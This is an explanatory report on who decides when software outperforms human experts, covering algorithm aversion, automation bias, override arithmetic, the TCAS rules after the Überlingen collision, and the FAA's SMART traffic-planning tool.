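# Who decides at work when an AI system outperforms the human expert

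## What it means for an AI system to outperform an expert, and who then decides

Pilots, nurses, doctors, judges, teachers and referees now work with software that predicts, diagnoses, measures or plans. On some tasks the software does better on average than the skilled people who used to decide without it. Both still get some cases wrong, though often different ones.

Suppose an employee cannot log in from home and asks the company's IT support desk for help. A machine-learning tool, built from thousands of past requests, lists the most likely fixes. The support worker who picks up the request has looked after the company's servers for fifteen years. She thinks the top fix is wrong and might break something else, but over the past year the tool's record has been better than hers. Someone has to decide whose answer takes effect when the two differ.

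An AI system outperforms an expert when it does better on average, on a stated measure, over a stated set of cases. It can still be wrong about a particular case, and the expert may know why, so its better record does not settle who decides.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it, and top executives who have the right to reject their divisions' projects often rubber-stamp them. The distinction, later applied to AI, is useful for describing disputes over who decides when an AI system outperforms an expert.

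Their model explains why. A superior and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike until someone studies them. With time and effort, the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E. The subordinate learns it with probability e. If the superior learns it, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If not, she is better off approving the subordinate's proposal, because a blind pick could easily be worse. So the subordinate in effect makes the decision with probability (1 − E) × e. If the superior is informed one time in five and the subordinate nine times in ten, the subordinate in effect makes 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the decisions, although the superior keeps the right to overrule every one. Overload and urgency both lower E, which shifts real authority to the subordinate without any change in the rules. The superior loses little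 by this if the two want roughly the same things, but a good deal if they do not.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the support worker is the superior and the tool is the subordinate. With forty requests waiting, she has no time to investigate each one, so she applies the top suggestion. She holds the formal authority, but the tool's output determines the result. The comparison is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has a career and preferences of his own, and software has neither. But the employer or vendor who chose what the software should optimise does have interests, and these may differ from the worker's or the customer's. Workers can also hold real authority without formal authority, as when a manager orders everyone to follow the tool but they quietly go on fixing things their own way.

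Employers and regulators can give a system three kinds of standing, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the expert does nothing. An advisory system's output has no effect unless the worker chooses to act on it. In a default with override, the output stands unless a person overrides it, which means deciding to depart from what the system recommends. A binding system leaves the worker no choice, either because she must follow the output or because it takes effect without her. A deference rule, which sets out when a worker must, may or must not follow the system, can mix these within one job. For example, the support tool might be binding for password resets and advisory for anything that involves a server.

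Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, describe a similar range, from people working alone to AI acting autonomously, with expert supervision in between. They expect tasks to move along this range as models improve. They place a "zone of uncertainty" between the stage where the model is a useful junior partner and the stage where it is indisputably better. In this zone, it is hard to tell how to divide the work between the expert and the model. They also point out that supervision only works if the supervisor knows enough to judge the advice. A supervisor who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one has the formal authority to override the model but little real control over the decision.

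### Formulas against judgment

Research on whether formulas beat experts is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of using the same information about a person. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the clinical method as a human judge thinking the information over informally, perhaps with colleagues, and the mechanical method as combining it by a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Meehl reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. According to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the formulas outperformed the people.

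In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of earlier studies. It found that mechanical prediction of human health and behaviour was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in fewer than half the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis). The advantage is real and appears across many fields, but it is moderate and should be checked for each system.

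Much of a formula's advantage over an expert comes from consistency. Chignell and colleagues note that a formula gives the same answer for the same file every time, whereas people's answers shift with mood, illness and forgetfulness. Those shifts only add error if they are noise, but if some of them reflect accurate knowledge about unusual cases, the expert still contributes something the formula does not.

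### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Meehl asked whether expert judgment or statistical prediction is more accurate. Most workplaces have both, so the result also depends on how people use the system's output, which they can misuse in two well-documented ways.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output although it is more accurate than one's own judgment. In the first of their five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues had 361 people play an admissions officer and forecast how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Participants first saw how well the model did on 15 applicants, how well they did themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the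 model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, this held clearly even among those who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. In the MBA task, the human forecasters' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's, so participants who chose their own forecasts could expect to earn less.

The design makes the mistake easy to identify, perhaps too easy, because the researchers built the model from the same information they gave the participants, so no participant could know anything relevant that the model lacked. The participants also were not admissions officers, and those in the laboratory studies were 21 to 24 years old on average. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that others cite the finding as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when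 it concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. In their own experiments, laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. National security professionals, however, heavily discounted advice from both, which made their forecasts less accurate.

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury had corporate IT support workers resolve requests both by hand and with a machine-learning tool that listed likely solutions. Only workers with a moderate amount of experience did significantly better with the tool. The least and the most experienced both tended to ignore correct advice, novices because they could not judge whether it was correct. Veterans were the best at catching the tool's errors, but they trusted their own understanding of the systems more than the tool. In interviews, they also said they would be answerable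 for anything an accepted suggestion broke, so their resistance seems to be more a response to who takes the blame than a quirk of psychology.

Having some control over the output seems to reduce this reluctance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up to their first paper, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This is a reason to allow overrides even if they don't improve the forecasts.

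The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as a substitute for looking and thinking. The two kinds of error it identifies are acting on a false alert and missing a problem because no alert came. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. She told the students with the aid that it was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

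Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.44, while students without the aid missed 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, students followed an average of 3.92, and only one student followed none. Excessive trust in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students underestimated its reliability, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

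Professionals do it too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in simulated flights shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire.

Algorithm aversion and automation bias call for opposite remedies, which makes it hard to write a deference rule. Making overrides difficult limits the damage from aversion but worsens automation bias. Encouraging people to trust their own judgment does the reverse.

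### What an average can hide

Whether a system is better on average depends on the measure. Chignell and colleagues warn that the standard scores for comparing models with people can mislead because some errors are more serious than others, and people and models tend to make different kinds. A system that makes fewer mistakes in total may make more of the serious ones. People can also disagree about what the system should predict. In the MBA studies, "success" was an equal blend of grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years on. A school that wanted to train founders of small charities would have little use for a model that predicted that blend well.

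The average also describes only the cases on which it was measured. In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues used data from 2006 to 2010 to build a model that ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, and tested it on 2011. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcomes, against 0.69 for people's forecasts. But the test covered the same fifty states only a year later. A hospital or employer that buys a system developed elsewhere faces a bigger change, because both the people and the way records are kept are different, and the system's lead may shrink or reverse.

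The expert may also have private information, meaning facts about a case that the system lacks. For example, the support worker may know that a colleague replaced a server last night. That fact does not appear in any past request, yet it may matter more to this request than all the past ones. But Allen and Choudhury note that experts can mistakenly believe they know something important that the algorithm has left out. The worker's confidence will not show whether she has such information, but a record of how her past overrides turned out might.

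### A thousand cases

Some arithmetic shows how good those overrides would have to be. Suppose the system is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the expert is right in 850, and they disagree in 150. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, which determines the rest of the table.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| System wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
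| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

In the 150 disagreements, the system is right 100 times and the expert 50. If the expert overrides the system in all of them, the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 850. If she overrides it in only 30 cases and is right in 20 of them, she adds 20 correct decisions and loses 10, so the total rises to 910, which is more than either she or the system would get alone.

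The result depends on which 30 disagreements she picks. If she picked them at random, she would be right in about 10 and wrong in about 20, and the total would fall to 890. In general, n overrides of which a fraction q are right change the total by n × (2q − 1), so the total rises only if more than half of the overrides are right. Even perfect selection could raise the total only to 950, because both are wrong in the remaining 50 cases.

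The table also shows how the expert can be overconfident when she disagrees with the system. She is right 85% of the time overall, so she may well feel about 85% sure, but she is right in only one in three disagreements. The disagreement is therefore evidence against her, and she needs a specific reason, such as last night's server replacement, to think that this case is one of the 50 she gets right and not one of the 100 she gets wrong. The records of hiring managers and bail judges provide some evidence on whether experts in real jobs choose their overrides this well.

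So far every mistake has counted the same. To drop that assumption, let p be the chance that the expert is right in a given disagreement. A right override avoids a loss of B, the harm that the system's error would have done. A wrong override causes a loss of C. On average, then, overriding gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × C, and it is worth doing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B).

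When both kinds of error cause equal losses, the threshold for overriding the system is one half, as before. Suppose instead that an inspector and a system both judge whether a machine part is faulty, and that passing a faulty part causes a loss of 4 while scrapping a sound one causes a loss of 1. If the system passes a part that the inspector thinks is faulty, overriding it avoids a loss of 4 if she is right and causes a loss of 1 if she is wrong, so she should override whenever her chance of being right exceeds 1/5. If the system rejects a part that she thinks is sound, the losses are swapped and the threshold is 4/5. With the same track records and the same losses, she should therefore be much readier to override the system when it passes a part than when it rejects one.

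This can change who counts as better. Suppose that in all 150 disagreements the system passes the part and the inspector objects. If her decision always stands, the factory avoids 50 losses of 4 and incurs 100 losses of 1, a net saving of 100, even though the number of correct decisions drops from 900 to 850. The factory should therefore let her overrule the system, although it is more accurate than she is.

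Someone has to put numbers on B and C to apply the rule, and the people affected may disagree about them. The worker's own losses may also differ from her employer's. If a wrong override would bring her nine times as much blame as a right one would spare her, her personal threshold is 9/10, and she will follow the system in cases where the company would want her to step in. Allen and Choudhury's veterans felt the opposite pressure, since they expected to answer for the advice they accepted. In both situations, the way the organisation assigns blame changes how often people override the system, even though their formal right to do so stays the same.

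## Collision avoidance in the air: why pilots must follow the alarm and not the controller

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on an airliner tracks other aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. The pilots must obey it even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. TCAS is therefore a binding system that takes precedence over the judgment of both pilots and controllers.

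Engineers wrote the rules and thresholds of TCAS by hand, so it is not machine learning, and few people would call it AI. It belongs in this report because pilots and controllers have worked with it since the 1990s, and because 71 people died while it was still unclear whether a pilot should obey the alarm or the controller.

### From transponder to advisory

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. Controllers' radar uses the replies to identify aircraft, and TCAS uses them to find traffic nearby. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how TCAS works. The system detects aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above or below. It uses their replies to compute each one's bearing, distance, height and closing speed, and then the time left until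 the two aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau.

For two aircraft flying straight at each other, tau is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. If they are 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots (0.2 nautical miles a second), tau is 35 seconds.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau drops below 48 seconds. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns amber. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but should not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by and the other crew would not know what manoeuvre they were making.

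Thirty-five seconds before the predicted closest approach, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio link so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without asking the controller first. TCAS keeps recalculating, and it can call for a faster rate or reverse the direction if the first advisory is not working. In 2002, controllers learned of an advisory only when a pilot found time to report it by radio.

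### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 was flying west at 36,000 feet, from Moscow to Barcelona, with 69 people aboard. A DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying north at the same height. Their routes crossed near the German town of Überlingen, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the control centre in Zurich.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace because his colleague had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights. A late Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen then forced him to keep moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone line, and the backup line was programmed incorrectly. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about the two aircraft more than two minutes before the collision but could not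 reach Zurich by phone. The Karlsruhe controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

The FAA's timeline, which draws on the flight recorders and radio recordings, gives the last 50 seconds.

| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
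| 43 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet, quickly |
| 38 | Instructor in the right-hand seat: "Descend!" | | |
| 36 | TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend; the captain complies | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 25 | Crew confirms the descent | | |
| 22 | | TCAS: increase descent | |
| 19 | | | Tells the Tupolev about traffic at "2 o'clock" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent | Busy at the other screen |
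| 8 | TCAS: increase climb | | |
| 5 | Copilot: "It says 'climb'" | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The copilot, who was sitting in a rear seat and had no assigned duties on that flight, had already raised the same objection when the first climb advisory sounded. He was told that the controller was guiding them down. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), records that all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

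The controller's order came too late to maintain the required separation, but might still have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time the aircraft met, so if the 757 had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it. The TCAS solution would also have worked if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

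### Was the Tupolev crew to blame?

The BFU named two immediate causes: the crew descended against the TCAS advisory, and the controller failed to notice the conflict in time. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised everyone involved except the 757's pilots.

Yet the Tupolev crew had followed its own manual, which described correct execution of controllers' instructions as "the most important tool" and TCAS as "an additional instrument". The manufacturer's TCAS guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but elsewhere told pilots to follow it even against a controller's instructions. The 757 operator's manual drew on an FAA circular that the BFU considered clear. According to the FAA's summary of the findings, both crews did what they had been trained to do. The BFU therefore listed incomplete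 and partly contradictory rules among the underlying causes, along with Zurich's night staffing.

The crew may also have misunderstood where the danger was. The controller placed the traffic at 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right, but Flight International reported that the 757 was at about 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left. The analysis *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* argues that this could have convinced the crew that there was a third aircraft that TCAS was not displaying. If so, climbing might have looked dangerous. But the controller gave the wrong position 17 seconds after the climb advisory, so the error can help explain why the crew kept descending, but not why they initially ignored TCAS.

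Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, places even less emphasis on the people on duty. Chris Johnson, a professor in Glasgow, criticised the BFU for saying little about how Zurich should have assessed the risks before starting maintenance that removed so much of the controller's support. He also found that Swiss air traffic organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near-misses with similarities to the events before the accident. In February 2004, before either report was published, a man who had lost his family in the collision went to the controller's home and killed him.

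### An earlier warning from Japan

Seventeen months before Überlingen, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided over Japan. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) describes what appears to be the same encounter, without naming the airline. (ACAS, or airborne collision avoidance system, is the general term for equipment like TCAS.) A controller noticed that a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were converging at 37,000 feet and tried to order the DC-10 to descend, but he used the wrong call sign. The 747's captain thought the order was for him and began to descend. His TCAS issued an advisory to climb, but he kept descending because he could see the DC-10 and his airline's procedures ranked visual avoidance above TCAS advisories. The DC-10's crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory.

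At the last moment the DC-10's pilot stopped descending and the 747's captain dived. The 747 passed a reported 10 metres below the DC-10. The dive injured about a hundred people.

When the Überlingen collision happened, EUROCONTROL was already preparing the bulletin, which urged pilots to follow every advisory. On 1 October 2002 the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, to require the same. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance.

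### Why a binding rule suits this case

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and TCAS instructs the first crew to climb and the second to descend. After reacting, each crew has 30 seconds left, enough to move 750 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. If the second crew descends as instructed, the vertical gap depends on what the first crew does.

| Crew told to climb | Vertical gap when the aircraft meet |
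|---|---|
| Climbs | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends at the same rate | 0 feet |

Even a weak response to a TCAS instruction helps, but an opposite one cancels the other crew's effort. EUROCONTROL's bulletin describes two incidents in which a Boeing 737 was already at its maximum certified altitude when TCAS instructed it to climb. One pilot climbed only 100 feet, which added 100 feet to the separation the other aircraft was creating by descending. The second pilot decided that he could not climb and descended instead, towards an aircraft that was correctly descending too.

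Overriding TCAS is worthwhile only if the pilot is likely enough to be right, and that depends on what the other crew does. Descending may be a good way to avoid a 757 that stays level, but it is dangerous if the 757 is descending on a TCAS instruction. If the other crew is complying with TCAS, a pilot who does the opposite of their own instruction has almost no chance of being right, however skilled they are.

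The controller usually has worse information than TCAS, although a rule that everyone obey the controller would also coordinate the crews, and might well have saved them at Überlingen. According to EUROCONTROL's bulletin, radar displays in 2002 typically refreshed every 4 to 10 seconds and showed height in steps of 100 feet, and the displayed height of a climbing or descending aircraft could lag by as much as 500 feet. TCAS updates every second and reads the height of suitably equipped aircraft in steps of 25 feet. A controller also has to notice the conflict, work out a solution and radio it to the crews, possibly while talking to someone else. TCAS produces a solution in under a second and sends it to both cockpits.

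There is also a selection effect, because a resolution advisory appears only when the usual separation has broken down or is about to. Controllers keep aircraft apart almost all the time, but that record is a poor guide to the few cases in which TCAS intervenes, since by then something has usually gone wrong on the ground or in a cockpit.

What pilots see out of the window can mislead them, even though it gives them information that the controller and the alarm system lack. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, the pilot of a small BAe 146 airliner could see a 747, but it was hard to tell that it was descending because its nose was still pointing up. The controller had also given him wrong information about the 747's height. The pilot descended despite an advisory to climb, and the two aircraft passed with a vertical separation of 100 feet.

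EUROCONTROL picked these cases to persuade pilots, so the cases cannot show how often a pilot who overrode TCAS would have been right. The argument for a binding rule rests more on the coordination problem and the quality of the data than on a count of good and bad overrides. That argument is weaker when only one aircraft receives an advisory, which is much more common. In the European radar data that EUROCONTROL later analysed, both aircraft received one in only 172 of 1,084 encounters. But a pilot with five seconds to react has no time to find out whether the other aircraft has also received an advisory, so a single rule is still sensible.

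### When pilots may refuse

ICAO's rule lets pilots disregard an advisory when following it would put the aircraft in greater danger. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, gives terrain and stalling as examples. A pilot whose aircraft is about to stall, which means its wings lose lift, cannot safely pull up to avoid traffic. An aircraft near its maximum height may also be unable to climb, but then the pilot should stay level and not descend. American guidance has been looser. It also lets pilots decline an advisory when they have definitely identified the other aircraft by eye and can keep clear of it, although the Japanese near-collision shows that this is risky.

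TCAS issues no resolution advisories near the ground. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, gives the limits as 1,100 feet for a climbing aircraft and 900 feet for a descending one. Engineers chose these limits to spare pilots needless alarms. On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan airport was below the limit when it collided with an Army helicopter, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but no instruction to climb or descend. Wagner, who led the aircraft systems part of the investigation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says TCAS worked as designed.

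### How often pilots comply

The rule is now well established. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, states that pilots must act on every advisory immediately, even against a controller's instructions. However, pilots still fly the aircraft, and they often do not follow the advisory.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, drawn from a year of radar data collected before mid-2020 in the busiest part of European airspace. They measured compliance in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory requires. By this measure, only 38% of crews were following the advisory correctly after eight seconds. Under Method B, which allows for the time it takes to change direction, the figure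 was 55%.

The methods' results differ most in the dangerous cases. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, reports that 34% of crews were moving in the wrong direction at eight seconds according to Method A, and 1% according to Method B.

For example, an aircraft may be descending at 1,500 feet a minute when it gets a climb advisory. Under Method B, the pilot has five seconds to react, and then the vertical speed should change by about 483 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, a pilot who has done exactly this is at −1,500 + 3 × 483, or about −50 feet a minute, so the aircraft is still sinking slightly. Method B allows another 300 feet a minute for imprecise radar data, so it accepts anything better than about −350. Method A can count the same aircraft as going the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method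 A overcounts opposite responses, and the airline association IATA recommends that airlines use Method B.

The lower estimate of wrong-way responses is therefore more believable, but Method B's other results are hardly reassuring. When TCAS instructed pilots to climb or descend rather than level off, no more than 33% complied fully by either method. By Method B, about 40% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. The table of vertical gaps suggests that those pilots still helped. The aircraft that followed their advisories correctly ended up further apart vertically.

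The radar data do not show why pilots did not fully comply. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of advisories and responding in the opposite direction to 6%. The most common reason for not following one, at 45%, was that they could see the other aircraft. So the belief that led the Japanese captain to descend seems to have persisted after the rule change. The survey's 15% is much lower than the radar figures, probably in part because pilots who respond too gently do not remember this as failing to follow the advisory.

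### What newer equipment changes

Pilots have traditionally switched off the autopilot and flown the advisory by hand, as the 757's captain did. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory instead. The aircraft then complies by default, which should reduce slow and weak responses. A pilot who is sure he can see the traffic can still disconnect the autopilot. Another Airbus function reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

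TCAS itself has changed too. Its designers improved the logic for reversing an advisory in version 7.1, so that it copes better when one crew does the opposite of what it should and the two aircraft keep converging. Its successor, ACAS X, goes further and replaces the hand-written rules for choosing an advisory. Its designers treated an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty. For each situation s and possible advisory a, they computed an expected cost:

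Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, which is small for disturbing the pilots and enormous for a collision. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best choice from there. The designers work backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advisory with the lowest expected cost in every situation, and they store the results in a large table that the aircraft uses in flight. In effect they decide in advance, for every pilot, how many needless alarms are worth accepting to prevent one collision.

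Bianco, a former air traffic manager, calls this method machine learning in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*. The term is generous, because the method computes the table from a model that engineers specify instead of learning it from examples. Bianco also notes that the model includes uncertainty about how pilots will respond, so the system no longer has to assume that they will obey perfectly. FlightGlobal reports that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, filters out many advisories when the risk is low. Fewer needless alarms might make pilots more willing to trust the rest, but there are no compliance figures yet to test this.

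The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets airlines fit ACAS Xa in place of TCAS version 7.1. In the United States, the NTSB has recommended requiring ACAS Xa on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. Wagner reported that in the NTSB's simulations of the Washington accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS. Letting it issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%, but it does not currently do so because it has the same height limits as TCAS.

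Collision avoidance systems such as TCAS cannot warn pilots about an aircraft without a working transponder, and they give no warnings when switched off. In a 14-day sample, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was out of service, switched off or not installed on 1.4% of airline flights.

The approval of ACAS X is a narrower precedent for letting AI overrule controllers than Bianco suggests. He concludes that regulators settled the question when they approved the system, and that the current argument over AI planning of traffic flow therefore comes too late. But he acknowledges that the authority of ACAS X covers one avoiding manoeuvre, applies only after other protections have failed, and ends when the conflict does. Planning software acts long before any conflict, when a controller still has time to disagree.

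## The FAA's AI planning tool and the air traffic controllers

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington. On 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 en route centres, which control aircraft flying between airports. SMART is formally an advisory system because its recommendations have no effect until FAA staff accept them, whereas pilots must obey a TCAS advisory within seconds. The dispute is about which staff may refuse a recommendation, and whether the FAA properly tested the tool and consulted controllers before they had to work with it.

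### What SMART predicts and recommends

Air traffic controllers keep individual aircraft a safe distance apart. Traffic managers work further ahead, deciding which routes flights should take and when, so that no controller gets more aircraft than they can handle. SMART is the FAA's AI planning tool for traffic managers. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, it is a "planning layer" alongside existing systems, and controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

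SMART combines about 200 streams of data. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, lists weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing among them, and the fact sheet adds airline schedules and airport capacity. The software uses these data to forecast where traffic will build up and how much each part of the airspace can handle. It then recommends changes to routes and departure times, and updates its forecasts and recommendations during the day.

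Some of the planning happens much earlier. Daleo reported in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months ahead. Nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm that early, so at that range the tool is presumably most useful for spotting schedules that put too many flights in the same place at once.

On the day of the flights, weather matters more. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that the FAA closes airspace around storms in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. If a line of storms lay across a busy route and SMART predicted that a gap would open at four o'clock, it might recommend sending twelve flights through the gap instead of the long way round.

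The FAA bought SMART from a startup, Air Space Intelligence, under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. Alaska Airlines already used the company's software to help its dispatchers plan flights. According to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the dispatchers were sceptical until the airline convinced them that the software was a decision aid. But planning for one airline is a much smaller problem than planning for a whole country, and Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country had a working tool like SMART.

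### Who decides on a recommendation

FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to individual air traffic facilities. Ryan reports that local management at each facility decides whether to implement them. In the storm example, a manager at the en route centre would accept or decline the plan for the twelve flights. If the manager accepted it, controllers would have to keep those flights apart in the gap.

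Three reviews give strong protection only if the reviewers check independently. Suppose each would catch 70% of bad recommendations. If their misses are unrelated, 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If the command center and the local manager trust the specialists instead of checking, 30% get through. A local manager might reasonably assume, particularly on a busy day, that two other offices have already looked for problems.

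Officials and the vendor both say that people remain in charge, but they do not always mean the same people. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers are in charge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, said of the traffic managers who operate the tool, "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge." In the chain that Ryan describes, managers decide whether to adopt the plan that sends aircraft to controllers, who decide how to separate those aircraft.

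### What the FAA's results leave out

The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the 50 days between its launch and 10 November, or three to four a day. The changes saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons in total. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. Neither city is near Washington, so it is unclear which flights the FAA counted in its Washington trial.

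The savings may well be real, but they do not show that SMART outperforms people planning routes without it. Traffic managers rerouted flights around storms long before SMART, and they might have found some of the same shortcuts. To measure what the tool adds, the FAA would need a comparison group, such as similar days when specialists planned without it. It would also need to count every affected flight, because moving one aircraft into a gap can delay another that would have used it.

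The FAA's figures also omit the recommendations that managers declined. If managers accepted 180 out of 200, the tool might be very good, or they might be approving almost everything without much thought. If they accepted 180 out of 2,000, they rejected most of the recommendations, and the average saving covers only the small share they selected. Even with the acceptance rate, the FAA would have to check what happened on the flights whose recommendations were declined to know whether the managers chose well.

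Minutes and gallons also don't measure safety. A shorter route can still send more aircraft into airspace where controllers are already busy. A safety evaluation would have to look at how often aircraft came closer together than the rules allow and how often controllers had more traffic than they could comfortably handle. Fifty days may be too short to detect a change in rare events, which is a reason to test the tool on recorded or simulated traffic as well.

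### The dispute over testing and consultation

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, says it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART. Its president, Nick Daniels, has described the tool as preplanning and said that humans will separate aircraft, so the union is not complaining that software has taken over that job.

Consulting controllers could have improved both the tool and their opinion of it. Controllers know which routes become unmanageable in bad weather and which official capacity figures are too optimistic. A vendor could learn some of this from the data, but probably not all. Controllers also need to know what information the tool uses before they can tell whether they have information it lacks.

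Twenty-five lawmakers wrote to Duffy and the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, on 9 October to ask for a pause. They wrote that frontline safety workers learned of the launch "mere days in advance or not at all" (Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The lawmakers had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They asked for the signed safety risk document, if one existed, and for details of any review steps the FAA had skipped or shortened to meet the launch date. They also asked whether the agency had met its obligations to consult or bargain with the unions.

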